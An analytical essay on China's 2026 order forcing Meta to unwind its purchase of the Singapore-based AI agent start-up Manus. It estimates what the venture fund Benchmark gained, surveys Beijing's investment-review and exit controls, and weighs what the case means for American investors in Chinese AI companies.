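Ten days after the announcement, China's commerce ministry said it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March, officials called Ji and the chief executive, Xiao Hong, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and cited by Quartz (2026). It is not publicly known whether they can travel now.

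On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to reverse the sale. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Translations differ on which foreign investment it banned. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) describes a ban on foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project", which seems to mean only Meta's purchase. Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) describes a ban on "foreign investment in Manus", which would keep out every foreign investor. The narrower reading is probably right, since Xinhua is the state's own news agency and law firms also describe the order as a ban on the acquisition.

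A Chinese agency had leverage over Meta's purchase of Manus even though Meta is American and Manus is Singaporean. Manus's two founders were in Beijing, and Meta sold about $18 billion of advertising to customers in China in 2024, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus. Meta said in March that the purchase complied with the law but later gave Manus up, and the advertising is a likely reason.

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data systems and told its own staff not to start new work on the platform. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. In August, Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026), citing one person close to Manus, reported that Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and others had paid Meta $2 billion for the company.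 It also reported that Tencent had taken over Benchmark's old stake and become the largest shareholder, and that Benchmark did not take part. Two people had separately told Reuters that the price would be at least $2 billion, according to DealStreetAsia's *Tencent in talks to become largest shareholder of AI startup Manus*.

Nobody has explained why Benchmark stayed out. Beijing may have excluded it, the firm may have worried about the Treasury, or it may have been happy with its profit.

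Manus told users in August that it would delete data some of them had created since December 29, the date of Meta's purchase. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a ChinaTechNews repost, quotes the company as saying it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world", which it did not name. In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a reported valuation of $4 billion, twice the price of the buyback two months earlier.

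### What Benchmark received

A person familiar with the matter told The Information that Benchmark had already paid out the proceeds to its limited partners when the order came. Frank Aquila, a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, said Meta would struggle to get the money back from Manus's investors. Meta got $2 billion from the new buyers instead, so it had little need to try. Benchmark therefore probably kept everything it was paid, but neither company has published the terms.

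The amount is also a guess. If Benchmark invested $60 million for between 10.4 and 12 percent of Manus, as Interconnected guessed at the time, its share of the sale was between $208 million (at a price of $2 billion) and $300 million (at $2.5 billion). That is 3.5 to 5 times its money in about eight months, and equal to about 50 to 70 percent of the $425 million fund. The estimate assumes that Manus issued no more shares before the sale and that Meta did not hold back part of the price. Caixin's source calls Benchmark the largest shareholder, which is surprising for a fund with 12 percent. Perhaps the source was counting only outside investors.

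So the reversal apparently cost the American venture fund nothing, but Meta, the American buyer, lost out. Meta sold its shares in Manus for $2 billion in August. If the $4 billion valuation in October included the new money, those shares were by then worth about $3.5 billion, so Meta gave up about $1.5 billion on paper. While Meta owned Manus, the company's annualized revenue grew from $100 million to about $500 million by June. Most of the benefit of that growth has gone to Tencent and the other Chinese investors.

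Benchmark was also lucky with the timing. If Beijing had acted before Meta paid, Benchmark might still own 12 percent of Manus. The stake would have been worth about $420 million on paper in October, more than Benchmark got from Meta, but the firm would have had trouble finding a buyer. AsiaOne cites a source saying Manus won't start the process of listing in Hong Kong until at least 2027.

The next fund to sell a stake in such a start-up will probably get a lower price, because American buyers now know that Beijing can reverse a sale. Suppose a buyer values a start-up at $2 billion but sees a 30 percent chance, a figure invented for this example, that Beijing will make it resell the company for $1 billion. The buyer should pay no more than $1.7 billion, so a 12 percent stake would bring in $204 million instead of $240 million. A cautious buyer might refuse to bid at all, or keep much of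 the price in escrow until Beijing has approved the deal.

Limited partners share this risk. Many fund contracts let managers recall money already distributed to limited partners, usually for a few years, to meet claims against the fund. A university endowment that receives a payment from a sale like this one should check how long that period lasts before spending the money.

### China's controls

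Beijing blocked the sale under its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. They cover direct and indirect foreign investment that may affect national security, in sectors that include internet services and "key technologies". *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a guide from the law firm O'Melveny, explains that the NDRC can review a deal that nobody reported to it, attach conditions or prohibit it. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final.

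An article published by Chambers points out that, on its face, the sale took place outside China, since the seller was a Singaporean company and the buyer was American. O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to any particular legal entity, which the firm takes as a sign that Beijing was concerned with where the company's technology and people came from rather than where it was based. It advises clients to assume that any AI company with Chinese origins may be subject to these reviews. It is less clear how Beijing would treat a company that Chinese citizens had started in Singapore.

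Other Chinese laws would not have given regulators the same power. China requires companies to get a licence to export certain technologies, and it added recommendation algorithms to the list in 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok. Export rules can stop a company from taking its technology abroad, and data rules can stop it from moving its users' records, but O'Melveny says neither lets regulators undo a change of ownership. China's competition regulator can intervene in a merger, but it would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons.

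Some of the other controls are law, while others are known only from press reports:

| Control | Status | What it can do to an investor |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review | Law since 2021; Beijing used it on Manus | Ban a purchase or reverse a completed one |
| Technology export rules | Law | Stop a company from moving its technology abroad without a licence |
| Overseas investment regulations | Regulations of mid-2026 | Make it harder for founders to move a business out of China |
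| Limits on listing through an offshore holding company | The securities regulator tightened its approach in 2026 | Close an exit that dollar funds have relied on |
| Exit bans | The power is in law; press reports describe its use on Manus's founders | Separate the founders from their company |
| Clearance for American money in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance | Reported only | Stop a new investment |
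| Wider limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups | Reported talks, not a rule | Stop a new investment, if adopted |

The overseas investment regulations apply to Chinese money and assets going abroad, so they affect an American fund mainly through the founder. If a fund backs a start-up in Wuhan on the understanding that it will move to Singapore, the start-up may be unable to get permission to leave.

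Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) connects the Manus order with the stricter approach to offshore listings. Together, the two policies restrict the usual ways an American fund cashes out, which are selling the company and listing it.

The unpublished controls may be harder for investors to deal with than the laws. A fund's lawyers can estimate the risk by reading the security review measures, but if an official instructs a founder by phone, the fund may not find out until the founder stops responding.

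Beijing does not seem to object to all foreign ownership. It never publicly objected to Benchmark's minority stake in the eight months Benchmark held it. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the order was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. The commentary was presumably meant to calm founders and investors, but if it reflects official thinking, selling a whole company to an American rival is much riskier than holding a tenth of it. The reported instruction to Moonshot suggests that even a small American stake in a frontier lab now needs approval.

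### Did American money draw Manus towards America?

Supporters of investing in Chinese AI companies can point to the first nine months of the Manus case. A Chinese team took American money, left for Singapore, declined money from Chinese local governments, built its product partly on an American model and joined an American company. If every Chinese start-up with American backing did this, the argument that investors bring talent and business to America would be very strong.

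Benchmark's role in this is less clear. Manus had its own commercial reasons to leave, and no public document shows that Benchmark required the move. Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund also owned shares and presumably did not object, since leaving would make the company more valuable.

Benchmark lost whatever influence it had over Manus when it sold its shares. A fund that persuades a start-up to move abroad also makes it more attractive to American buyers, and the sale to Meta prompted Beijing to intervene. Supporters could reply that Benchmark might have kept Manus in Singapore for years if it had refused Meta's offer. But its limited partners would probably have been unhappy to see it turn down four times their money, so the profit motive that brings American investors to China can also lead them to sell and lose their influence.

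The change of ownership may end Manus's business with American AI labs. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority Chinese corporate ownership may now cover Manus, though how the founders and the Chinese investors divided the shares isn't public. If Manus was spending a fifth of its $500 million in revenue on American models (a hypothetical share), the labs could lose $100 million a year, more than Benchmark invested in Manus.

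Opponents of funding Chinese AI companies see the case as proof that the Chinese state can take back a company even after it leaves China. Manus moved its staff and headquarters to Singapore and Beijing still decided who could own it, so such a move doesn't give investors much protection. The security argument against funding had seemed weaker for companies that moved abroad. Manus's largest shareholder is now Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as having ties to the Chinese military. In June, Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

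Even so, China recovered less than the headlines suggest. Beijing could make Meta sell the shares, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned in five months of working with the Manus team. Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office even after the founders were stuck in China, and it isn't known how many of them later left with the company. Beijing also didn't show that it could direct the company's work, which is what matters for the military argument. Choosing a company's owner is easier than making engineers in another country build something for the army, and an agent that writes market research has little use as a weapon.

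Other people see a deal that both governments punished. American officials questioned the investment because the company seemed too Chinese, but it was becoming American enough that Chinese officials reversed the sale. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) tells investors to plan for risk from both governments. This reading seems the most useful for a fund manager, because steps that satisfy one government can provoke the other. For example, when the company closed its Chinese offices, it became easier to defend in Washington but looked to Beijing as if it were escaping.

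But "punished" is too strong a word for what has happened to Benchmark so far. If the Treasury found that Benchmark should have filed a notice, it could fine the firm up to $120 million on a $60 million investment, or between half and four-fifths of the estimated gain. There is no sign of a fine that large.

### Political risk falls on the winners

Interconnected argued for the investment on the grounds that political trouble is just one more way a start-up can become worthless. The post discussed trouble from Washington but did not mention Beijing. Benchmark made several times its money despite trouble from both governments, so the investment looks good in hindsight.

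The argument still has a flaw, because governments rarely bother with start-ups that fail. Beijing is most likely to want to keep the one great success that pays for a fund's failures. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten Chinese companies. Nine fail, and the tenth would return $300 million. If Beijing blocked the sale of one company at random and wiped out its value, the fund would lose $30 million on average, but if Beijing always chose the winner, the fund would lose the whole $300 million.

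A blocked sale doesn't necessarily wipe out the investment, since the fund can still sell to Chinese buyers. Tencent and its partners paid the full $2 billion for Manus. But Manus's revenue had grown fivefold in half a year, and a fund can't count on that kind of growth. Chinese buyers will usually offer less if they know that Americans are not allowed to bid.

The Manus case proves that Beijing can undo a completed sale, but not how often it will. An investor would have good reason to stay away if Beijing reversed one sale in three, but little reason to worry if it reversed one in a hundred. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls the order likely the first publicly reported ban of its kind in Chinese AI. To estimate the risk, an investor would also need to know how many similar sales went through without trouble and how many the parties dropped after an official privately discouraged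 them. Nobody has published either number.

Manus was also far from typical. Chinese state media had celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, the buyer was one of the largest American AI companies, and the order came a few weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing. The Chinese government might take no interest in the sale of a little-known maker of inspection cameras to a packaging firm in Ohio.

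The case is equally weak evidence that investing in Chinese AI companies is profitable. People know about Benchmark's profit because the deal was famous. A fair assessment would count the returns on every similar investment, including those in start-ups that are unknown because they ran out of money.

A fund could try to reduce the risk by asking for the NDRC's approval before a sale, which O'Melveny says may be wise when foreigners are buying important Chinese technology. Approval would protect the buyer from a reversal after it has paid. But asking also gives Beijing a chance to refuse, which could leave the fund with shares that only Chinese investors are allowed to buy. Before investing, a fund should therefore estimate what those investors would pay for the company, and decline if the deal makes sense only at an American buyer's price.
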